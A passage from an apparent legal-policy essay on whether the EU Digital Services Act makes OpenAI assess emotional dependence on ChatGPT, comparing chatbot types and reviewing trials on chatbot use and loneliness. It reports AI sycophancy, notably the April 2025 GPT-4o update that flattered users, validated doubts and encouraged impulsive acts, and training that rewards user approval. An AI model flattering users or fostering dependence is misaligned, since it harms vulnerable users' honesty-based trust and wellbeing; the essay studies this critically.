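The argument against coverage starts from the same definition. When ChatGPT answers only from what its model learned in training, it does not search any websites. It also has no index in the ordinary sense, because the model generally cannot trace a statement back to a particular page. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a trained model stores and retrieves knowledge in a way that is "functionally analogous to indexing", and that a stricter reading would put form over substance. But an encyclopaedia stored on a laptop also answers questions on almost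 any subject, and it is not a search engine. Recital 119 does not support their reading, because it describes chatbots that do search the web.

The functional argument is even weaker for emotional conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse would overlook the technical differences because both kinds of system meet people's "information needs", but Lena, the invented user from the first section, was not looking for information when she told her chatbot that she was homesick.

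No court had interpreted the search-engine definition for generative AI when Verfassungsblog published its article in February 2026. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have both challenged their designations in the EU courts, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. In September 2025 the General Court upheld the designation of Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. So a service can qualify even if part of it falls outside the legal category, but this does not settle which duties apply to that part.

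### Conversations that never search the web

ChatGPT can serve the same person as both a search engine and a confidant. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If that is still roughly right, about half of queries involve no search, and these probably include most of the conversations in which emotional dependence develops. The most important unsettled question about the designation is whether OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of those conversations.

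Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one of those related systems. The designation does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

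That claim is useful to the Commission but narrow, because a power to investigate does not itself impose a duty on the provider. The Commission could demand information about the chat function to understand how search works, even if OpenAI had no obligation to reduce dependence in ordinary chats. The words "where applicable" also leave open what counts as related.

OpenAI could rely on recital 15, which states that where the DSA covers only some of a provider's services, its rules apply only to those services. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. In January 2026, the Commission also designated WhatsApp's public broadcasting feature, Channels, but not its private messages. By analogy, a designation of ChatGPT would cover its search but not its private chat.

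The analogy is imperfect. Recital 14 keeps private messaging outside the definition of an online platform because the sender chooses a limited number of people to communicate with. A conversation with a chatbot has only one person in it, so that reason does not apply. The functions are also much harder to separate. A WhatsApp user has to leave a chat with a friend to open a channel, whereas ChatGPT searches and converses in the same window, uses the same model for both kinds of reply, and can run a search without being asked. A user who asks about insomnia may get one reply based on a web search and the next from the model alone.

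Still, these differences only remove a reason for excluding private chat, and do not show that a conversation about a quarrel with one's sister is part of a search engine. If every function that shares a model with a search engine were a "related system", a company that put one model into its search engine, word processor and toys would have to assess all three under the DSA. That would be hard to reconcile with recital 15.

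A middle position seems the most defensible. The model and the way OpenAI trains it are surely systems related to search, because the model writes the search answers. If OpenAI trained the model to be more agreeable, the change would affect its answers about the medical advice it finds online, so OpenAI would have to consider the change in the risk assessment. Any correction to the model would probably carry over to private chats. ChatGPT's memory would also be covered insofar as it shapes searches. A feature that serves only conversation, such as a persona meant for companionship, would be much harder to bring under the law.

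Under this reading, the DSA would cover causes of dependence in the model better than causes in the product built around it. But a provider could still describe the risk narrowly. For example, it could assess whether agreeable answers mislead people who search for health advice, and ignore users who talk to the same model every night.

### What the search-engine label leaves out

The DSA's strictest duties, in Articles 33 to 43, apply to both very large platforms and very large search engines. Other rules apply only to online platforms. Two of these matter for emotional dependence, but ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not subject it to either.

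Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) treats Article 25, along with Articles 34 and 35, as particularly relevant to addictive design. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and is the basis for the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors.

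Suppose a chatbot responds to "I should go to bed" by pleading with the user to stay. If the chatbot were part of an online platform, a regulator could argue that the plea was manipulation that Article 25 prohibits. If it were part of a search engine, the Commission would have to show that the provider had assessed the risk badly or done too little about it, which takes longer and gives the provider more room to defend its choices.

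The loss of Article 25 has a limited effect, because the article excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. Those laws apply to chatbots whether or not they are platforms, and a chatbot's plea to a paying customer could well fall under the law on unfair commercial practices. The loss of Article 28 matters more. OpenAI must still assess risks to minors under Article 34, but it has no separate DSA duty to keep them safe, and the detailed guidelines for platforms do not apply to it directly.

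If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that publishing custom GPTs makes ChatGPT partly an online platform, Articles 25 and 28 would apply to that part even if it falls below the threshold of 45 million users. The Commission has not classified ChatGPT this way. In its press release, it describes ChatGPT as already subject to the general rules for search engines, and applies the platform rules to Reddit and Roblox.

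### Four chatbots compared

| Chatbot | Type of service | Monthly EU users | Systemic-risk duties | Articles 25 and 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated search engine | 185.6 million for search | From January 2027, but disputed for chats without search | No, except perhaps for custom GPTs |
| Chatbot built into a designated social network | Part of an online platform | The network has at least 45 million | Yes, through the network | Yes |
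| Large general-purpose chatbot with search, not designated | Probably a search engine | Threshold not established | Not yet | No |
| Companion app with private chats and no search | Neither | Few | No | No |

A chatbot inside a designated social network is the easiest to cover, because the Commission does not have to classify the chatbot or count its users. The network's provider already has to assess the risks of the whole service, and a companion character that messages teenagers would probably need its own assessment before launch. The Commission used this route in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its network, after people used Grok to make sexualised images. That case concerns illegal content, but the duty to assess a new function applies equally to harm to mental well-being.

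The route works only inside the designated service. If a company also offers the same chatbot through its own website, that version has to meet the three conditions separately. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* has separate case studies for Copilot in Microsoft's search engine, Gemini among Google's services and ChatGPT as a standalone application. A chatbot's position within one app can also matter. The Commission designated only the Channels part of WhatsApp, so Meta could argue that a chatbot in a user's private chat list is outside the designated part.

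Large general-purpose chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app can also search the web. Neither was among the 28 services designated by the end of August 2026, so they avoid the duties for now, though perhaps not for long. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* concludes that the Commission's test depends on what a service does rather than what its provider calls it, so any assistant with live web search could qualify once it has enough users. The Commission has taken a similar approach under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies. Search Engine Journal reported that a July 2026 decision lets chatbots with search functions qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine.

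For these rivals, coverage could depend on how users are counted. A chatbot might have 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom only 35 million ever trigger a web search. If only those searchers count, it falls 10 million short of the 45 million threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone, partly because the system itself decides when to search. The question didn't matter for ChatGPT, since its searchers alone far exceed the threshold. The wording favours counting only searchers, because a user must have seen "indexed" information, but the Commission can set a counting method for new kinds of service.

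The companion app is the furthest from being covered. It may count as a hosting service because it stores what users write, but that brings only basic duties, such as reporting suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. It doesn't publish anything on its users' behalf or search websites, so it is neither a platform nor a search engine. Even with 60 million EU users, it would be outside the systemic-risk rules, though adding web search might bring it under them.

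Some companion apps are closer to platforms. Character.AI, for instance, lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, much as users can publish custom GPTs. If that makes it an online platform, Articles 25 and 28 apply however many users it has, unless the company is small enough for the exemption in Article 19 (fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets). The systemic-risk duties would still apply only if it had at least 45 million EU users.

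The user threshold can reasonably be defended. The DSA's drafters wanted to put the heaviest duties on the services that could affect the most people, and consumer and data protection law still apply to the rest. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a thousand of ChatGPT's EU search users became dependent on it. That would be about 186,000 people, and a companion app with 500,000 users would need a rate of 37% to harm as many. It is much harder to defend the rule that a companion app of any size can avoid those duties because it neither searches the web nor publishes its users' content. The drafters designed the search and platform categories for services that find or spread information, and these categories have little bearing on whether people come to depend on a chatbot. Unless legislators write rules for companion chatbots, the apps most clearly built to encourage attachment may have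 the fewest duties under the DSA.

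## Assessing emotional dependence as a systemic risk

Under the stricter duties, OpenAI must first assess the risks of ChatGPT, by January 2027. Lawyers still disagree about whether the assessment must cover chats that involve no web search. If it must, OpenAI will have to explain how people come to depend on ChatGPT, estimate how many do and how badly it affects them, and identify which parts of the service make dependence more likely.

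### Where dependence belongs in the assessment

Article 34(1)(d), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers negative effects on minors and on public health, along with "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being. The word "serious" applies only to the last of these. Read literally, the provision requires a provider to assess any foreseeable negative effect on a 15-year-old, such as lost sleep before school, but only serious effects on an adult. Losing most of one's friends would presumably count as serious, and feeling a little flat when the chatbot is offline would not. Lena, who stopped returning her sister's calls and twice failed to quit, is a borderline case, and no authority has yet set the threshold.

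The effects can be "actual or foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for proof of harm before it assesses the risk. In its July 2026 report, the European Board for Digital Services also distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has happened, and says the risk alone obliges a provider to act.

Article 34 covers the whole service, including its algorithms, and recital 83 mentions addictive "interface design" only as an example. This answers the objection a provider could raise that a chatbot's replies are not interface design. For minors, recital 81 also supports assessing emotional dependence as a risk to the rights of the child.

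The assessments that social media companies have published are mostly examples of what to avoid. DSA Observatory found that Meta did not treat mental well-being as a separate risk area, reasoning that effects on health are relevant to every area. Meta's reports contained no dedicated analysis of the harm that engagement-driven features might do. TikTok listed ten systemic risks in 2023, none of them about excessive use, and added a category for "online well-being" only in 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its investigation. If OpenAI likewise treated emotional dependence only as part of other risks, it could easily fail to measure it at all.

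Google is a closer precedent because it also runs a designated search engine and has accepted that addiction belongs in the assessment. In its 2025 assessment, quoted by the Board, Google considered "behavioural addictions in minors" among the risks of Search, though it rated the risk of underage access higher.

The Board's report treats compulsive use as an established risk. It says such use may impair people's autonomy, sleep, attention and control over their time, and that providers themselves mentioned effects on relationships and mental stability. It adds that engagement-based recommender systems may lead to addiction-like behaviour even when none of the content is harmful. This last point is useful for assessing chatbots, whose replies often look harmless one at a time.

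The report covers chatbots themselves in much less detail. Apart from its general concern about minors' mental well-being, it mostly repeats warnings from civil society groups about sexual abuse material, misinformation, cyberbullying and grooming. It does not list chatbots among the risk factors for physical and mental well-being. That omission is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because the Board worked mainly from the reports of 25 designated services, none of which was a stand-alone chatbot, and its reporting period ended six months before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

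### How many users make a risk systemic

The DSA does not specify what share of users must be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the best available figure for ChatGPT. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to the chatbot, and that 0.03% of messages contain such signs. These signs include exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional dependence, although signs in messages are weaker evidence than harm in users' lives.

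Platformer applied the rate to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got about 1.2 million people worldwide. For the EU, the obvious base is the 159.1 million monthly users that OpenAI had declared when the Commission designated the service, as PPC Land (2026) reported:

0.15% × 159.1 million ≈ 239,000 people

The newer figure of 185.6 million users would give about 278,000. In both estimates, the rate and the base come from different populations. OpenAI measured the rate among weekly users of the whole service, worldwide, in 2025. The base is a monthly average of people in the EU who used ChatGPT's search function. Including monthly users who visit only once, and are probably less attached, would make the estimate too high, while leaving out people who never search would make it too low. The calculation therefore gives only an order of magnitude, in the hundreds of thousands of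 people.

The rate itself is also uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimates may change materially, and that a system looking for something rare has to tolerate false alarms. If 1,000 of a million users are dependent, a detector might find 800 of them and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other users, or 999 people. The estimated rate would be 0.18%, within a factor of two of the true 0.1%, but more than half of the people flagged would not be dependent, and 200 dependent users would be missed.

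The share of messages must be interpreted with similar care. If the flagged users wrote no more than anyone else, about one in five of their messages would show a sign of attachment. If they wrote five times as much, the share would be one in 25. A provider that checked a random sample of messages could therefore find few signs of attachment, even in the accounts that matter most.

A rate of 0.15% may be enough, because a harm can evidently count as a systemic risk even if most users never encounter it. The Board includes content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders among the systemic risks to well-being, while acknowledging that these do not affect the general population. A sceptic could still say that some people in any population this large will form unhealthy attachments to almost anything, and that many of these users were lonely before they opened ChatGPT. That is probably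 true of some of them.

A better reason to call the risk systemic is that the harm to different users has a common cause. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT replies to everyone within a day or two, so one mistake in training reaches every susceptible user at about the same time. Even if nine in ten of the 239,000 turned out to be false alarms or harmless cases, about 24,000 people would remain. Article 34 requires providers to consider severity and probability, so a small share of affected users should lower the rating of the risk but not excuse a provider from assessing it.

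### What makes the risk larger

Article 34(2) lists factors that every assessment must consider, including algorithmic systems, advertising and the provider's use of data. For a chatbot, the most important is probably the training objective, because it affects every reply. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which score replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. A useful assessment would list these signals with their weights and identify which could rise as a user becomes more dependent. Thumbs-up ratings clearly could rise. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily, but that could rise too, because a dependent user may be very satisfied for months.

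A chatbot's persona comes partly from training and partly from the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported on two ChatGPT system prompts published by a user known as Pliny. The earlier one included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the later one called for engaging "warmly yet honestly" and avoiding flattery. Matching the user's tone is pleasant in small talk but could be harmful when the user is in despair. When OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer again in November 2025, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that a change that improves the experience for most people could endanger isolated or vulnerable users. An average rating across all users would not show that difference.

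Memory counts as a data practice as well as a product feature. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made the model's excessive agreement worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Memory also makes leaving harder, because if Lena switched to another chatbot, she would have to explain her sister, her job and every quarrel again.

ChatGPT's human-sounding advanced voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Early testers had told the voice mode "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that voice made no difference in the study and that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. A provider should therefore be wary of judging a feature's risk by how human it seems.

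Notifications could matter more for a chatbot than for a feed, because a chatbot can ask how the call with your sister went rather than announce a new video. People may find it harder to ignore a question that seems to come from someone they know. The assessment should cover what triggers these messages, and especially whether the chatbot sends more of them to people who have started to stay away.

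The provider's source of income affects all these choices. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertising on ChatGPT's free tier, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the company will have to account for its advertising system in the assessment. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that advertising rewards a company for holding users' attention and learning intimate things about them, and that emotional attachment keeps users from moving to a competitor. Goutbeek gives the example of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI withdrew and then restored within days, after protests from users who had become attached to it.

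Subscriptions create a different incentive. Longer conversations use more computing power without bringing in more money, but the provider gains a lot from subscribers who cannot bear to leave. An advertising-funded provider should therefore look most closely at time spent and personal disclosure, and a subscription-funded one at renewals and attempts to cancel.

Providers need to rate features in combination as well as separately. Civil society groups told the Board that features which are harmless in isolation may become harmful together. A chatbot that remembers everything, for example, is probably riskier if it also agrees with everything. There is little evidence from which to calculate the combined effect. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little evidence of general causal links between design features and relational harm. The ratings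 will therefore involve a lot of judgement, which recital 90 suggests providers should discipline by using the best available science and testing their assumptions with the groups most affected.

### What a provider could measure

The Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. A chatbot provider could measure both but would also need other indicators, because people use chatbots for work and because much of the harm is to users' other relationships.

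| Indicator | What the provider would count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time sessions | Long personal conversations after midnight, on repeated nights | Dependent users who talk by day; it also flags shift workers and people with insomnia |
| Return frequency | How often a user comes back, and how soon after ending a chat | The user who has one long conversation every evening; it also flags office workers |
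| Share of emotional conversations | The proportion of a user's chats about feelings or relationships, and how it changes over months | Dependence in practical form, such as asking what to reply to every text; it also flags a short bad spell after a bereavement |
| Failed attempts to stop | Deleted accounts that users reopen, cancelled subscriptions they restart, messages about wanting to cut down | People who never try to stop, and those who try without telling the chatbot |
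| Displacement of human contact | Survey answers about time with other people, and mentions of cancelled plans | Most of life outside the chat, and users who had little contact to lose |

The two indicators from the TikTok case would probably miss Lena's dependence, because she talks to the chatbot for about an hour in the evening and doesn't reopen it many times a day. The other three would be more likely to detect it, because her conversations became steadily more personal between November and January, she tried twice to quit, and she has withdrawn from her sister.

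Failed attempts to stop are perhaps the most informative of the five, since they separate people who like a chatbot from people who want to use it less and can't. They also deserve attention because users who ask ChatGPT for help to stop using it may be getting some of its weakest replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a newer ChatGPT model had improved greatly in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

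Displacement is the hardest to measure and the easiest to misread. Goutbeek points out that an hour with a chatbot is worrying if it replaces an hour with friends or a therapist, but may be an improvement if it replaces an hour alone or on social media. The logs look the same in both cases, so a provider would have to ask users, ideally more than once, how they spent that time before.

Measuring the last three indicators also intrudes on privacy, because it involves analysing some of the most private conversations people have. Article 34 requires providers to consider fundamental rights, including privacy and data protection. A provider could reduce the intrusion by classifying conversations automatically, keeping only totals, and surveying only volunteers, though volunteers may differ from the worst-affected users.

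With evidence of this kind, OpenAI could write something more useful than TikTok's single rating for all "Online Engagement Risks". An entry might read roughly like this (the ratings are invented):

> Some people who discuss personal matters with ChatGPT come to rely on it, cannot easily cut back, and withdraw from other people. The severity is high for minors and for adults in crisis, and medium for other adults. The probability is low for any one user, but it is close to certain that some users will be affected each year. The main causes are agreeable replies, memory, and the weight given to user ratings in training. The evidence comes from a six-month follow-up of new users, an opt-in survey, and tests of long conversations. The number of people who recover without help is unknown.

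In the entry, the provider commits to claims that an outsider could check. It also admits a gap, which it would then have a reason to fill before the next yearly assessment.

### When a new model needs its own assessment

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows why the duty to assess critical changes before launch matters for dependence. OpenAI was not yet subject to the stricter duties when it completed the rollout on 25 April 2025, so it broke no DSA rule by skipping such an assessment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

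The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of honesty) in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about emotional over-reliance.

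Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and the next day it began to restore the old model.

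A trial that favors the model users approve of is particularly bad at detecting this sort of risk. Lena would have given the new model a thumbs-up for agreeing with her about her sister. The danger was also foreseeable, at least broadly. A month earlier, OpenAI and MIT had published their finding that the heaviest users fared worst, and OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the suggestion for months.

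Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before deployment, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Nobody has shown that this change contributed to the mistake, but under the DSA a provider could not drop a systemic risk from its assessment just by revising its own framework.

Whether such an update would trigger the duty today depends on how "functionalities" in Article 34 is read. OpenAI could argue that a retrained model with the same name and buttons is not a new functionality. TikTok Lite's rewards were a visibly separate programme. On the better reading, the answer depends on the update's effect. Otherwise a provider could change its chatbot's whole character without an assessment, yet might need one to add a minor button.

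That reading does create a practical problem, because a full assessment of every update would be a heavy burden. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, about one every ten weeks. A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of dependence tests on every update and carry out a full assessment only if the results changed by more than a preset amount.

In those tests for the April update, testers could have run the old and new models through the same conversations, each simulating weeks of use. They would count how often each model accepted a one-sided account of a quarrel, encouraged a tired user to stay, or suggested talking to someone else. They would test the changes together because the fault lay in their combination. In the trial with real users, OpenAI could have tracked late-night returns and the share of emotional conversations as well as approval, and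 reported results separately for its heaviest users.

Even a careful trial before launch would have missed a lot, because dependence may take months to develop. Such a trial can find replies that seem likely to encourage dependence, but not the dependence itself. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, and in February 2026 it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

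OpenAI's automated test used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. It rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 50% for the August version. A provider can therefore compare two models on this behaviour before release, but the scores do not measure whether fewer people became dependent. They also depend on OpenAI's idea of a good reply, and the clinicians it consulted on sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

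Article 34 leaves another gap because its duty to assess risks before launch covers only features that would have a critical impact on risks the provider has already "identified". If OpenAI left dependence out of its January 2027 assessment, it could argue that a later update did not affect any identified risk. The Commission could reply that the omission was itself a breach. It took a similar position in May 2026, when it found that the online marketplace Temu had failed to assess the risk of illegal products diligently. That was its first decision against a company under the risk-assessment rules.

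### Whether slow, relational harm fits

Some critics doubt that risk categories can capture this kind of harm. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that vulnerability to a companion chatbot often emerges during the relationship, so nobody can fully specify it in advance. Lena fits their description. In September she was a healthy 24-year-old with a job and a sister who rang her, and no list of vulnerable groups would have included her. Teo and colleagues add that existing laws are poorly suited to the timing of the harm, the lack of clear intent behind it, and its origin in a relationship.

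The objection mainly concerns the EU's AI Act and has less force against the DSA. Article 34 of the DSA does not require intent, and it has no closed list of vulnerable people. It also requires a new assessment every year, which suits a slow-developing harm better than a single check before a product goes on sale.

A provider has to foresee that some people who start by drafting emails will become dependent, like Lena, but it doesn't have to predict which ones. Goutbeek notes that many people who come to treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist began by using it for practical tasks. A provider could follow everyone who joined in a given month and see how many move from drafting emails to confiding in the chatbot every night, and how many of those later try to stop. This would reveal a gradual change that a yearly snapshot of all users would obscure.

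The Next Web made a narrower version of the objection, that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is "not clearly a search risk". This is a serious problem if the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search function. But it concerns which conversations the law covers, not whether dependence can be a systemic risk. Article 34 lists the same risks for search engines and platforms.

The same warm, attentive replies may help one person through a divorce and draw another away from friends, so an assessment that reports average well-being could hide the harm. If 100,000 users felt slightly less lonely while 5,000 lost most of their friends, the average might well improve. But Article 34 requires providers to assess negative effects, so the benefits to the larger group do not cancel the harm to the smaller one. Those benefits become relevant under Article 35, when the provider has to choose measures that protect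 the 5,000 without taking away something that helps the rest.

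## What studies show about chatbot use and dependence

Some studies find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find that they deepen it. These findings appear to conflict partly because the studies use different methods. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to a chatbot, or to one version of it, so they can show what the chatbot caused. A survey comparing heavy users with light ones can't show this, because people choose how much they use a chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more.

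Most of the effects are small. Researchers usually report them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people in a group differ. A fall of 0.1 SD in loneliness would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th.

### Does using a chatbot cause loneliness or dependence?

In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

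None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The heaviest users fared worst, but this is only a correlation, although people often cite it as evidence that chatbots cause dependence. Lena had just moved to a new city and would probably have been lonelier by January even without a chatbot, and her loneliness gave her a reason to use one. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could only compare versions of ChatGPT with each other.

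Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported on the same trial in *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* and also analysed ordinary ChatGPT use. They searched more than 4 million conversations automatically for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. Very heavy use was correlated with signs of dependence in this data too, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, but it doesn't show whether heavy use leads to dependence or dependence leads to heavy use.

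In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked the common services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the two-week group, whose members also met people in person more often. Two weeks after the ban ended, that group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD.

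This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, but it bears more on the displacement of human conversation than on emotional dependence. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, conversations they would otherwise have missed. Their general well-being didn't change significantly, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in problematic use two weeks later.

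The trial has some weaknesses. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably in part because the control group earned much less. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and some may have expected to feel better. More importantly for emotional dependence, the researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who had tried to quit a chatbot and failed might well have refused, so the trial may have excluded the people regulators worry about most.

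The effect was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but it didn't vary with how much time they spent using ChatGPT each day. If heavy daily use were the main cause of the loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. This is another reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of harm.

In an observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they tended to report more loneliness later, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

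In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots, which may then make the loneliness worse. This is plausible and would fit Lena's winter, but the evidence that chatbots worsen loneliness depends on one survey question. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where more people talk to a chatbot for company, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Chatbot use at the start didn't directly predict well-being a year later. People who were still heavily engaged after a year had slightly lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with others in person. These indirect links were tiny, between 0.02 and 0.03 SD. Because the researchers measured later chatbot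 use, in-person contact and well-being in the same survey, they can't tell which changed first. Some people may have turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends.

The study is more useful for showing how use develops. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later, even after accounting for how much they did so at the start. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI altogether, so not everyone ends up heavily attached.

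### Warmth, agreement and goodbyes

Researchers have better evidence on particular design choices, because they can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trial, which tested the effects of varying how strongly a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship. Such a chatbot makes jokes, claims feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows a personal interest in them.

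The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, ranging from cold to extremely warm. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or politics, and to use a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

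On average, people given the warmer versions became more attached. On 100-point scales, they scored 6 points higher than people given the colder versions on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling that the chatbot understood them, and about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. These differences are modest, but because people were randomly assigned to the versions, the warmth fairly clearly caused them.

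Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues compared their versions with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that commercial models had become more relationship-seeking. On their scale, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version, the effects peaked at about 0.5, and the median 2025 model scored 0.28. If the trend continues, ordinary chatbots will get closer to the level that makes people most attached.

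In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet their attachment grew over the same month, as shown by greater sadness at parting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

About 23% of participants showed this pattern. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person developed it. When the warm version was combined with emotional conversations, the figure was one in 11. Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of "dependency formation", which is reasonable as an early warning. But the pattern falls well short of emotional dependence, since a participant could show it without losing sleep or friendships.

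Warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a separate study, whose participants talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that the politics group improved and the emotional group stayed the same. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise people between the two studies.

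Memory had very little effect on attachment, even though participants could easily tell that the chatbot remembered them. This is some evidence against the idea that memory makes a chatbot riskier. But a month of ten-minute conversations may be too short for memory to matter.

Agreement is a separate trait from warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers gave all three chatbots the same instructions on tone to isolate the effect of agreement.

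By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend less time with other people, so the agreeable chatbot seems to have affected only how they felt about that time, at least within three weeks. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, meaning the researchers had planned to look at it but not as one of their main tests. Another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it heavily.

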